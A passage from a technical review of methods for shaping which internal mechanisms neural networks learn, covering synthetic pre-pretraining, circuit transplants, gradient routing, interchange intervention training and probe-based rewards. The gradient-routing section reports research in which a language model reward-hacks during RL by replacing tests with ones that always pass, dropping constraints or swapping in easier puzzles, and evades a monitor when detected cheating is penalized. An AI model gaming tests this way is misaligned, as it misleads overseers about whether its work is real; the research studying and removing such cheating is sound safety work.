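A second experiment gives more reason for doubt. Arar and colleagues trained networks to identify which of four fertilizer treatments a banana plant had received, starting with photographs from which they had removed the background. On full photographs, the best of these networks reached 64.6% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for ordinary training. When the researchers removed the background from the test photographs, the best network's accuracy fell to 54.1%, while the ordinary network's was 58.8%. If the curriculum had taught the network to use only the plant, removing the background should have lowered its accuracy very little.

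Arar and colleagues also describe two cases where the method should fail. In the first, the wanted features are too weak to support a solution. For example, a network that starts by identifying people from their noses will switch to better features as soon as it sees whole faces. In the second, the network would have used the wanted features anyway, so starting with them changes nothing.

A curriculum can make training easier without specifying what the network should learn. *Being Friends Instead of Adversaries* (Marullo, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2021) used a second network to alter the inputs early in training, making them easier to classify, then phased the alterations out. This improved generalization, especially with noisy data. But the second network makes whatever changes reduce the classifier's loss, so it could make a shortcut more prominent if that shortcut is the easiest thing to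 learn.

### Training on synthetic tasks before text

In a more radical version of the same idea, developers briefly train a language model on strings generated by a simple program before training it on any text. Researchers call this pre-pretraining or procedural pretraining. The strings contain no facts or words, so the model can learn only ways of processing sequences.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on sequences of brackets before training them on text. The bracket language that worked best had many kinds of bracket. Every bracket had to close eventually, but pairs could cross, as in "([)]". They chose this language because it has long-range dependencies like those of human grammar and because theory suggests that transformers can learn it reliably. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained first on about 30 million bracket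 tokens, needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to match the loss that a model trained only on text reached after 1.63 billion. That is 33% fewer tokens, with each bracket token replacing about 17 tokens of text.

The rule behind the brackets mattered. Random strings made the model worse at predicting text, and strings that copied only the short-range statistics of the brackets helped less than the brackets themselves. Beyond a certain amount, further bracket training hurt.

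Hu and colleagues also looked for the mechanism inside the model. After the bracket phase, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the model on text and switched off the other half. The model predicted text better with the bracket heads than with a random half, so it was still using what it had learned from brackets. But on some kinds of grammar questions, it did worse than a model trained only on text.

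Different pretraining tasks build different skills. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that training on nested brackets raised a small transformer's accuracy at finding an item in a long list from 10% to 98%, while training on a cellular automaton, which repeatedly updates a row of cells by a fixed rule, helped more with a form of addition. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the symbols in the training strings, and also when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. Shuffling the weights doesn't change their sizes, so the benefit did not come merely from starting with weights of a better size.

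A small change to a training task can make it harmful instead of helpful. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, trained models to track a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. The models later did better on multi-step questions, by up to 3.9 points on one benchmark. The gains appeared on questions where each step uses the answer to the previous one, with no consistent gain on questions that compare separate facts. The researchers then changed one rule, so that the first item added was the first removed. Models trained on this version did worse on the questions than models that started from random weights. All the models predicted text about equally well, so a developer could not have detected the bad choice from the loss on text.

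Even when the method works, it may not work for the intended reason. Hu and colleagues believed that training on brackets prepares a model for grammar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with three model sizes and four mixtures of text. Average scores on ten benchmarks rose by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations, but grammar scores improved reliably in only one. The models improved more consistently at recalling a list from earlier in the text, which resembles matching a closing bracket to its opening one.

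Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried a task of removing duplicates from a list. It lowered benchmark scores by 7.2 points on average. They suggest that a model can solve it by remembering which symbols it has seen, without learning to find a particular earlier position. Jiang and colleagues had found the same task helpful for predicting text, so its effect seems to depend on details of the setup that nobody has identified.

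The retrieval explanation also has a weakness. In one of the longest runs, after 100 billion tokens of web text, the model with bracket training scored 1.6 points higher on the benchmarks but was slightly worse at recalling lists. Researchers can reliably say that these tasks change what a model learns, but they are less sure which mechanism the tasks encourage.

### How long the head start lasts

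Shinnick and colleagues found that the benefit of the stack task depended on when it came in training. It helped most before the text, less partway through it, and not at all after it. When the task came first, the advantage remained at every checkpoint they tested over 2.7 billion tokens of text.

The longest runs come from Yamaguchi and colleagues. At 3 billion parameters, models with bracket training scored 1.1 to 1.2 points higher than ordinary models after 21 billion tokens of text, and 1.2 to 1.6 points higher after 100 billion. On one mixture, the model scored higher after 63 billion tokens than the ordinary model did after 84 billion, so about 1 billion tokens of brackets replaced at least 21 billion tokens of text. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was smaller, at 0.6 points, but it was still present after 75.5 billion tokens. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports another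 lasting difference. After training on formal logic and then 100 billion tokens of text, a model with about a third of its weights set to zero was about as accurate as an ordinary model with all of its weights.

Most of the long runs used a single random seed, which is a serious limitation. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) trained small models on six European languages with three seeds per setup. Of the 48 setups at their smallest model size, 20 saved text tokens with every seed, 6 lost with every seed, and 22 saved or lost tokens depending on the seed, so a single run can be very misleading. English did best, with consistent savings in 7 of 8 setups. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also mattered. Of the 20 consistent successes, 15 used the tokenizer that more often kept each bracket symbol whole, and 5 used one that split the numbers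 standing for brackets into digits. The models were trained on only 655 million tokens of text, so these results don't rule out steadier gains in longer runs.

When the head start lasts, the text probably helps preserve it. Predicting text rewards a model for finding and reusing earlier information, so training is unlikely to undo a mechanism that does this. With the colored digits, however, color predicts the answer throughout training, so training keeps rewarding the shortcut. Developers therefore can't assume that a mechanism will last as long as these language models' head start if later training doesn't reward it.

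## Setting starting weights and routing updates

A developer can also build a wanted mechanism into the starting weights, as in the linear example that started on the intended cue. For a deep network, developers usually copy such weights from a network that already has the mechanism.

### Copying a circuit from a trained network

Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick (2023), in *Instilling Inductive Biases with Subnetworks*, first trained transformers to compute a + ab modulo 7, the remainder after division by 7. To find the weights that compute ab alone, they trained a mask that sets some weights to zero and keeps the rest, until the remaining weights gave the right value of ab. They copied these weights, roughly 3% to 7% of the total, into a network with random weights elsewhere. They then froze the copied weights and trained the others on a new task, a² + ab.

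The training data left the new task ambiguous because a and b were equal in 1,000 examples, so a² + b² would have given the same answers. The researchers added between 10 and 10,000 examples with independently chosen numbers and tested the networks on more pairs of that kind. With 1,000 added examples, networks with the copied weights were almost always right, while networks trained from scratch averaged 50.6%. Copying the same number of randomly selected weights also helped, but those networks needed about six times as much data to reach perfect accuracy.

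Freezing a mechanism doesn't force the rest of the network to rely on it. In a second experiment, the researchers found a subnetwork of an image classifier that recognized objects by shape. It correctly classified 73.8% of test images whose texture had been removed by filling each segment with its average color. They copied and froze the subnetwork, then trained the remaining weights on ordinary images. The full network classified only 55.6% of the textureless images correctly, probably because the new weights used texture. A network trained from scratch classified 24.7% correctly.

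Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, transplanted the induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases. Their source was a language model with 127 million parameters, trained on 100 million words of English. To find the circuit, they gave the model random tokens twice in a row and measured where each attention head looked during the repeat. They identified two heads that record the previous token and four induction heads. They copied these into a model with random weights, trained it on 30 million words, and compared it with a model that had started from all the internal layers of the source:

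| Copied into the random model | Share of the full advantage in predicting text |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| Six circuit heads | 15% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer and six circuit heads | 79% |
| Circuit built by hand | 102% |

The heads depend on the first layer because it supplies a constant signal that the previous-token heads use to find their position. The researchers built the last circuit from a few measurements of the source model, without copying any weights. Its success shows that the advantage came from the circuit's function, not from knowledge of English.

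Most of the advantage disappeared once ordinary models formed their own induction circuits, after about 15 to 30 million words. The inherited circuit survived, however. When Fittschen and colleagues trained three models from the same source, the induction heads ended up in nearly the same places. But as with the bracket training, predicting text rewards the inherited mechanism, which probably helps preserve it.

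### Starting from a smaller model

The post *Attempting to influence transformer representations* describes a test using Domineering, a game of placing dominoes on a board. The author trained a small transformer to evaluate positions and to predict, for each sector of the board, how many more vertical than horizontal moves were legal. The author copied this model into the first three layers of a larger transformer and set the output weights of the new parts in those layers to zero, so that they changed nothing at first. The larger model then trained on the game without the sector task, so this training did not directly reward the copied representation.

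It learned faster than a model with random starting weights but kept little of the sector representation. A probe on the third layer explained about 33% of the variation in the sector counts, compared with 28% in the ordinary model. The gap shrank throughout training, and the author could not tell whether it would eventually close.

Copying can also help a network avoid memorizing first. Some networks fit their training examples early and generalize only much later, a pattern called grokking. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a small model until it partly generalized, then copied its embedding, the part that turns each input into a list of numbers. They multiplied the embedding by a random matrix to fit a larger model, then trained all of the larger model's weights.

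In one task, the label was the product of two numbers, each +1 or −1, hidden among 79,998 small noise values. An ordinary network with 2,048 neurons fitted 400 training examples by the fifth pass through the data but began to generalize only around the 80th. A network with three neurons can't exceed 75% accuracy because the task has four patterns to learn, but starting with its embedding allowed a larger network to generalize without the delay. Xu and colleagues proved that the delay disappears in the product task and observed the same effect in modular arithmetic. They could identify the solution by its test accuracy, since a memorizing network does badly on new examples.

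### Changing the scale of the starting weights

A cruder method only scales the random starting weights up or down. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained transformers on a number x followed by two instructions. Instructions 1 to 4 mean "add 5", "add 1", "subtract 2" and "subtract 8". For 14 of the 16 ordered pairs, the training answers followed both instructions. For the pair (3, 4), the researchers deliberately used x − 6 instead of x − 10, and they left out (4, 3). A network that composes the instructions should answer x − 10 to (4, 3), while one that treats (4, 3) the same as (3, 4) should answer x − 6.

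The researchers drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer. If d is 100, raising γ from 0.5 to 1 shrinks the typical weight from 0.1 to 0.01. Networks with small starting weights tended to compose the instructions, and networks with larger ones tended to ignore their order. With very large weights, deep networks failed even on the pairs from training. Training adapted the whole network to one solution or the other. In the composing networks, the first attention layer combined x with each instruction separately, while in the others it combined the two instructions first.

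Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to complexity. Small weights have to grow during training, and learning four instructions requires less growth than learning ten unordered pairs. But they reported the best accuracy from nine learning rates, so the results are better evidence of what each scale can achieve than of what it typically achieves. Small starting weights again did better on more realistic language tasks, but the researchers had also increased weight decay, so they can't attribute the gain to scale alone.

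The scale of the starting weights encourages the wanted solution only when that solution is the simpler one, which it was not in the linear example. A developer can search for more specific starting weights through meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) reports that this reduced, and sometimes eliminated, the differences in what various architectures tend to learn. Starting weights can also affect which version of a single mechanism a network learns. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studied a three-layer transformer in which three induction circuits compete, and which one wins depends on the starting weights.

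### How gradient routing works

Starting weights influence only where training begins. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, controls which weights each example can change throughout training. A typical use has five steps:

1. Set aside a region of the network for one kind of data, such as extra neurons for text about viruses.
2. Run each example through the network and calculate the loss as usual.
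3. Calculate the gradient and multiply it by a mask that depends on the example. A 1 lets a weight learn from the example, and a 0 blocks it.
4. Update the weights with the masked gradient.
5. After training, delete the region if the final model should lack what it learned.

In its simplest form, the update to weight w_j on example x is

Δw_j = −η·m_j(x)·∂L(x)/∂w_j,

where η is the learning rate and m_j(x) is the mask.

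Suppose a model's output on unwanted examples is k + d, where k is a weight the developer will keep and d is one the developer will delete. The target output is 1, and both weights start at 0. If the developer labels every unwanted example, the mask blocks updates to k, and training with squared error ends at d = 1 and k = 0, so deleting d removes the behavior completely.

Suppose the developer labels only half of the unwanted examples, mixed evenly with the rest. Unlabeled examples update both weights, so d moves twice as far as k and training ends at d = 2/3 and k = 1/3. Deleting d removes two thirds of the behavior. Data filtering would discard the labeled half and train k on the rest, so k would reach 1 and none of the behavior would be removed. If all the labeled examples came first, d would reach 1 before the unlabeled ones arrived. The unlabeled examples would then produce no error,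 and k would stay at 0. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

### Where a behavior is learned and whether it is learned

Routing lets the network learn the behavior in weights the developer will delete, so unlike a penalty, it creates no pressure during training to rebuild the behavior elsewhere. Routing controls where the network learns the behavior, but whether the final model has it depends on the deletion and on how much of it the other weights also learned.

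Cloud and colleagues showed the separation in a network that compresses images of digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs them. They routed updates from images of 0 to 4 through one half of the numbers and updates from images of 5 to 9 through the other, and added a penalty on the size of the numbers. The network learned to reconstruct every digit. A separate decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but gave nearly the same output for all images of 0 to 4.

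Deleting a region can also damage wanted abilities. In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed updates from 20 virology-related tokens to a set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on weapons-relevant biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then tried to restore the biology by retraining on two examples. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology text and 0.03 above on ordinary text. Deletion had removed something specific to biology, but this was visible only after the repair.

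### Larger models and missing labels

The original method usually masks the gradients of activations, which also disturbs the gradients of earlier layers and lets some unwanted information reach the kept weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead calculate all the gradients normally and then mask those of the weights. They also switch off the deletable weights during training on some of the wanted data, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

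They tested the effect of missing labels by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

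One experiment removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed about 5% to 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same loss on general subjects. Relearning biology to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict data filtering. It took only 13 million tokens after a method that tries to erase knowledge once training is finished.

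*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. The models had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized programming language, so a developer could train once and switch modules on for trusted users. With complete labels, routing closely matched the results of training separate models on filtered data. Training small add-on weights separately for each subject did too, so when the labels are good, it is hard to justify routing only by its ability to remove knowledge.

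That comparison changed when the researchers labeled only half of the data. With its modules removed, the routed model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. The models that used filtering or add-on weights were as good as an ordinary model after 85%. Routing removed more, but the model still retained much of its knowledge of the subjects.

The loss in general performance varied. In a test on children's stories, the routed model performed as well as an ordinary model that had completed 94% of its training, compared with 96% for filtering. In a variant with 4 to 20 modules, the figure was about 88%. Letting labeled text update the shared weights more often helps the model learn a subject but makes the subject harder to remove. Roland and colleagues could adjust this tradeoff by changing how often they blocked those updates. In the test on the four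 subjects, they allowed them half of the time.

### Routing when the detector misses things

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the model produces its own training examples. Penalizing the bad behavior that a monitor detects can therefore train the model to behave badly in ways the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether routing avoids this problem.

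Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to return both a solution and the code that tests it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing a constraint from the test, or substituting an easier puzzle. A monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. The researchers added two sets of neurons to the model, one of which they would later delete. Answers that the monitor flagged updated only the deletable set, and other answers updated both. The researchers also trained the model on separate coding problems with the deletable set switched off.

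Penalizing flagged answers eliminated the first kind of cheating, but the model learned to remove the constraint in about 26% of its answers. With routing, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers before the researchers deleted one of its two sets of neurons. After the deletion, cheating of all kinds fell to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers updated both sets of neurons on every answer and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so deletion alone did not explain the result.

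Routing worked here partly because it left the reward unchanged. The detected cheat already earned full reward, so training put little pressure on the model to switch to a cheat the monitor would miss. In smaller environments, undetected cheating appeared during training, and removing the deletable weights still reduced it. Absorption could explain this, but the evidence is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled Spanish text mainly updated the deletable weights, whereas Ward and colleagues did not see as strong a separation in exploratory tests on their small environments.

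They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and the researchers labeled a fifth of those. The model never cheated when prompted to, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, so the benefit was much less clear. The comparison used 99 tasks and one training run per method.

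Routing can fail if the model cheats on every answer, because it then has no honest answers to learn from. Honest answers also update the deletable neurons, so deletion can remove useful skills. In the smaller environments, routing often left the model worse at the intended task than a reward penalty did. Undetected cheating can survive if it relies on different features from detected cheating. Ward and colleagues chose environments where reward penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often a developer would need routing instead.

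## Extra losses and rewards for a preferred mechanism

Developers can also add a term to the training objective that rewards a network for using the wanted mechanism, if they can measure that use. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, measured it by swapping activations between inputs. Their method, interchange intervention training, trains a network to match a causal model, which is a small program with named intermediate variables and a rule for computing each.

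### One step of interchange intervention training

The developer first assigns a group of the network's activations to a variable in the causal model. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source.
2. Run the base again, but replace the assigned activations with those from the source.
3. Make the same swap in the causal model and record its output.
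4. Update the weights to bring the network's output after the swap closer to the causal model's.

The loss, summed over pairs of a base b and a source s, is

L = Σ ℓ( C(b, z ← s), N(b, a ← s) ).

Here C is the causal model, N is the network, z is the variable, a is the group of activations assigned to it, and ℓ is an ordinary loss that compares two outputs. The arrow means that z or a is set to its value on the source. The gradient flows back through both runs, so training changes the weights that produce the swapped activations as well as the weights that use them. If the loss is zero for every pair, the network responds to these swaps exactly as the causal model does.

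Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network should answer true only if both of its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it calculates

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and answers true if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is positive. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. The causal model stores each input in its own variable and then combines them, so the developer assigns h₁ to the first variable and h₂ to the second.

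With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, swapping h₁ makes both variables true in the causal model, which answers true. The network calculates 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and answers false. When both inputs were true, its result was above zero only because of two cross terms of 0.05, so each hidden number carried part of the other variable's contribution. No ordinary input could have revealed this, because none produces h₁ = 0.45 together with h₂ = 0.5. After one update on this swap, the network's result is about +0.13, and it matches the causal model on all 32 possible swaps, up from 26.

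### What the swaps contribute

In a larger test, the network saw four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determined which of the other three to report. The training images never showed certain digits in certain positions, such as a 2 at the top right, and the test required those missing combinations. Geiger and colleagues compared several ways of using the same causal model:

| Training | Accuracy on missing combinations | Swaps that match the causal model |
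|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 21% |
| Extra loss for reading each digit from its activations | 0% | 21% |
| Activation swaps within the same position | 0.1% | 17% |
| Activation swaps across positions | 94% | 95% |
| Swaps of image parts across positions | 91% | 92% |

No training image had a 2 in the top-right position, but swapping across positions can put the network's representation of a 2 there. Swapping pieces of the images themselves can also put a 2 there, and it worked almost as well. Much of the gain therefore probably came from supplying the missing combinations, and less from matching the causal model's structure.

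Another test separates the two effects better. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Recombining phrases in the training sentences gave perfect accuracy, but swaps inside the resulting model rarely gave the same results as the corresponding swaps in the causal model. Interchange intervention training came close to 100% on both measures when the researchers assigned the variable to the sixth layer or later. The method doesn't always generalize. When a model had to follow commands in a grid world, the method raised accuracy on unseen combinations of size and shape from 42% to 66%, but accuracy on an unseen direction of travel rose only from 0% to 0.3%.

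### A readable value can still go unused

The second row of the table shows that a simpler method can fail. Developers often add an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective alongside the main task, to make an intermediate value easy to read from the activations. In the digit test, the network learned to make the digits readable but still failed completely on the missing combinations.

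Training can also leave such a loss almost unchanged. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained a standard network to sort lists of 16 numbers, with an auxiliary loss on every intermediate step of insertion sort, an algorithm that moves one number at a time into place. The loss on the final answer fell quickly, while the loss on the steps barely changed. When the researchers decoded the network's activations at step 4, they found a fully sorted answer for 32 of 64 lists, though insertion sort itself finished none of those lists before step 14.

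They then redesigned the network so that each position had to return to one of a few discrete states after every step. Trained only on lists of 16 items, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 items correctly. But the redesign needed extra supervision about the state of the algorithm's inner loop, and without it the network failed even on lists of 16. Neither the redesign nor the usual auxiliary loss was enough alone.

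Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found a similar problem in language models trained to report their own activations. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports correlated closely with the true values. But when the researchers replaced an activation with a different number, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to predict the activation from other information that correlated with it.

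To make the reports depend on the activation itself, Tang and colleagues replaced it with random values during training and trained the model to report those. Their objective is

w·L_natural + (1 − w)·L_replaced + β·L_KL,

where w balances natural against replaced values and β sets the strength of a KL penalty. Reports then followed the replaced values much better. Reports of natural values improved too, most of all on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali. This is good evidence that training on the mechanism can improve behavior that the training data don't cover.

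However, the benefit carried over to other positions in the text but not to neurons or layers left out of training. The models also used partly different attention heads for natural and replaced values, and some heads became active mainly when a replaced value was unusually large. A network could therefore lower a swap loss with mechanisms that work only during swaps, so a developer has to test natural values as well.

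### Closing off the rest of the network

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that interchange intervention training also leaves a gap, because it never swaps activations that have no assigned variable. In their example, a network should compute 3x + 2. Suppose the assigned part outputs 3x + 2, while two unassigned parts add x and −x, which cancel out. The network then gives the right answer on every input and after every swap of the assigned part, but swapping just one of the unassigned parts changes the answer.

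Gupta and colleagues closed the gap by penalizing any change in the output when they swapped an unassigned part. They weighted this penalty at 0.4 to 10 times the other terms, depending on the task. Unassigned parts often had large effects on the output without the penalty, and much smaller effects with it. So reliably encouraging one mechanism required prohibiting the others. This prohibition can be very broad because the causal model identifies which parts should matter, so training can penalize the effects of all the rest.

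Even then, training may not reach the target. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until every swap in the validation data gave the right result. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same procedure to 30 more programs, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program on new inputs.

### A causal model written in advance

The developer has to supply both the causal model and its assignment to activations, and the assignment matters a lot. In the digit test, Geiger and colleagues found that each variable had to be assigned to the activations directly above its part of the image, and that assigning variables to layers near the output didn't work. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) proposes a method that needs no causal model. The network learns to predict the effects of interventions on its own parts, but the developer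 doesn't get to choose the structure.

Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, tried interchange intervention training on a problem for which experts had already written a causal model. They used a simulator of glucose and insulin to train networks that predict blood sugar after a meal in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. To fit the simulator to a simple network, they compressed its many time steps into one and cut two feedback loops. With this simplified simulator, the method lowered the average error at all four prediction times, although the results of individual runs overlapped with those of ordinary training. With the feedback loops restored, none of their four network designs improved on every measure. Esponera and Cinà warn that if the causal model is wrong, training will align the network with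 the mistake.

The Nested rule from the bracket task would be easy to write as a causal model with a running count as its main variable, but nobody can write a comparable program for giving accurate answers about medicine, history and law.

### Using features to reward corrections

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used a method that needs no such program. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as facts. Checking such claims with a larger model and web searches is too expensive to repeat for every sample in reinforcement learning, so they trained probes to predict the results of those checks and used the predictions as the reward.

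Their model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter language model from Google. They had it write long answers to about 21,000 questions. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used web searches to check about 5 million claims from the answers. It found support for 65%, marked 23% as unsupported, and left the rest undecided. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the repairs. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

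These labels trained four probes, all of which read Gemma's activations:

| Probe | What it predicts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Which tokens belong to the same checkable claim | Monitoring |
| Classification | Whether the claim is a hallucination | Monitoring |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right claim | Reward |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error without adding another | Reward |

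During reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, and the monitoring probes flag each claim that scores at least 0.7. In response to a separate prompt, the model maintains, retracts or corrects a flagged claim and writes a suitable continuation. It makes 32 attempts per claim, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards.

In outline, the reward is a product of three scores:

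reward = legibility × substance × probe score.

The original Gemma scores the text on whether it is readable and whether it specifies what was wrong. The matching reward probe supplies the last score, so a correction gets little reward if it is either fluent but useless or unreadable.

Under the full rules, unreadable text earns −0.2, and text that is vague or doesn't carry out the chosen action earns 0. Otherwise, a correction earns its probe score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95, or capped at 0.65 if it fails a stricter test of substance. Retractions are easier, so they earn 0.65 × (probe score − λ), where λ is an adjustable penalty. With λ = 0.1, a correction that scores 0.8 can earn 0.8, but a retraction with the same score earns 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. Training raises λ when more than 40% of the attempts are retractions and lowers it when fewer are.

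### Why the reward probes read a frozen copy

A frozen probe doesn't change while the model trains. Prasad and colleagues also froze the model they probed, running their reward probes on a copy of the original Gemma. This copy processes the text that the trained model generates, and the probes score the copy's activations.

If the probes read the trained model's own activations, training could raise the reward by changing how the model represents a bad correction, without improving the text. If they read a frozen copy's activations, only different text can change the reward. Training could still find text that misleads the probes, so the researchers also used the legibility checks and a KL penalty to keep the text natural. How far developers should trust frozen rather than retrained probes is disputed.

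### Where the 58% reduction came from

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It included the trained model, the monitoring probes, and a choice among 32 attempts at each correction. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts, and their averages over three random seeds give the following counts:

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Contribution |
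|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | None |
| Trained model without corrections | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the errors that corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part of the fall from 15.8 to 9.6 came from the text after a correction, where the model had its own corrections in context and made fewer false claims. It also made about 7% fewer claims overall, but that explains only a small part of the fall.

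So 48 of the 58 points depended on running the monitor and inserting corrections while the model was in use. The original Gemma achieved a 31% reduction with the same monitor and no training. Training still mattered a lot because it improved the corrections. With one attempt per claim, the share of correctly flagged errors that the model fixed or properly retracted rose from 21% to 56%, and the total reduction was about 57%, nearly as high as with 32 attempts.

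Other uses of the same data did worse. Fine-tuning Gemma directly on the graded repairs gave a 39% reduction with the monitor, in a single run, and no improvement without it. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers rewarded the model according to its own written ratings of its corrections, and it hallucinated more. They didn't repeat that experiment with the final method, but they did compare probe scores with written ratings for choosing among 256 corrections by the untrained model. Choosing by probe score led to a successful repair for 34% of correctly flagged errors, and choosing by written rating did so for 22%. The activations evidently contained information about the corrections that Gemma couldn't express in its written ratings.

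The training also made the model give up more true claims. About 15% of the monitor's flags were mistaken. When wrongly asked to reconsider a true claim, the original Gemma maintained it roughly 38% of the time. The trained model almost never did, probably because the reward gave nothing for maintaining a claim. The 13 points already take these new errors into account. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken retraction derailed the rest of the answer. In one, the model said it had never heard of the court case it was describing, then kept retracting whatever it wrote about it.

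Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so any consistent mistakes it made could have inflated the measured improvement. The researchers manually checked over 500 examples to reduce this risk.

### Cost and the state of the probes afterwards

Prasad and colleagues put the cost of computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps at $3,818. Gemini's web searches alone would have cost about $344,000, which makes the probes about 90 times cheaper per rewarded attempt. That comparison leaves out the cost of the labels for the two reward probes. Gemini graded about 659,000 repairs to produce them, which would have cost about $23,000 at the same price of $35 per thousand searches, assuming one search per repair. With the labels included, the probes are about 13 times cheaper for this run, though a developer could reuse them in later runs.

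The probes still worked on the trained model's activations. The monitoring probes caught 61% of its hallucinations, compared with 62% of the original model's. When the researchers used the reward probes to choose among 32 corrections, the model resolved about 55% of the correctly flagged errors, whether the probes read activations from the trained model or the frozen copy. A developer can therefore run the system without keeping the frozen copy in memory. Goodfire reports that the approach kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

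This is encouraging, but training never rewarded the model for changing the activations that the probes read, and the KL penalty discouraged large changes in its outputs. The probes might not stay as effective if the reward depended directly on the trained model's activations.

### Whether the reward shapes the mechanism

Interchange intervention training and Prasad and colleagues' feature reward both use activations, but only the swap loss in interchange intervention training depends on how the network being trained computes its answer. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have different swap losses, as in the example with two true-or-false inputs. The feature reward depends only on the text the model writes, which the frozen copy then scores, so models that write the same corrections earn the same reward regardless of their internal computation.

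The feature reward therefore encourages a behavior without specifying a mechanism. A model could earn the reward by recalling facts more reliably, recognizing its own uncertainty, or learning which phrases tend to precede a successful correction. The frozen copy prevents training from altering the model's activations to fool the probes, but it therefore also gives the developer no direct control over those activations.

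The 10-point improvement without corrections is the best sign of a broader internal change. The reward applied only to repairs, yet the model also made fewer false claims in ordinary answers while making almost as many claims overall. Its output probabilities had moved further from the original model's on false claims than on supported ones, although the difference was small compared with the variation between answers. Prasad and colleagues also compared activation patterns for text from the two models, but they ran all of the text through the original Gemma, so the comparison can't show what changed inside the trained one. They say the mechanisms behind the improvement are still elusive. Replacing activations, as Tang and colleagues did, could test whether the trained model's corrections depend on an internal estimate of whether a claim is true.

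## Penalties on unwanted features, representations and reasoning

A developer who can't describe the desired mechanism well enough to reward it may still be able to name something the network should not use, such as a watermark on a photograph. Training can then penalize the network for depending on an input, for representing a concept in its activations, or for writing certain things in its reasoning. How well this works depends largely on whether training can change what the penalty measures.

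### Penalizing sensitivity to an input

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, developed an early method for penalizing a model's reliance on unwanted input features. One of their motivating examples was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to the hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of return, because patients with asthma in the training data had received better care.

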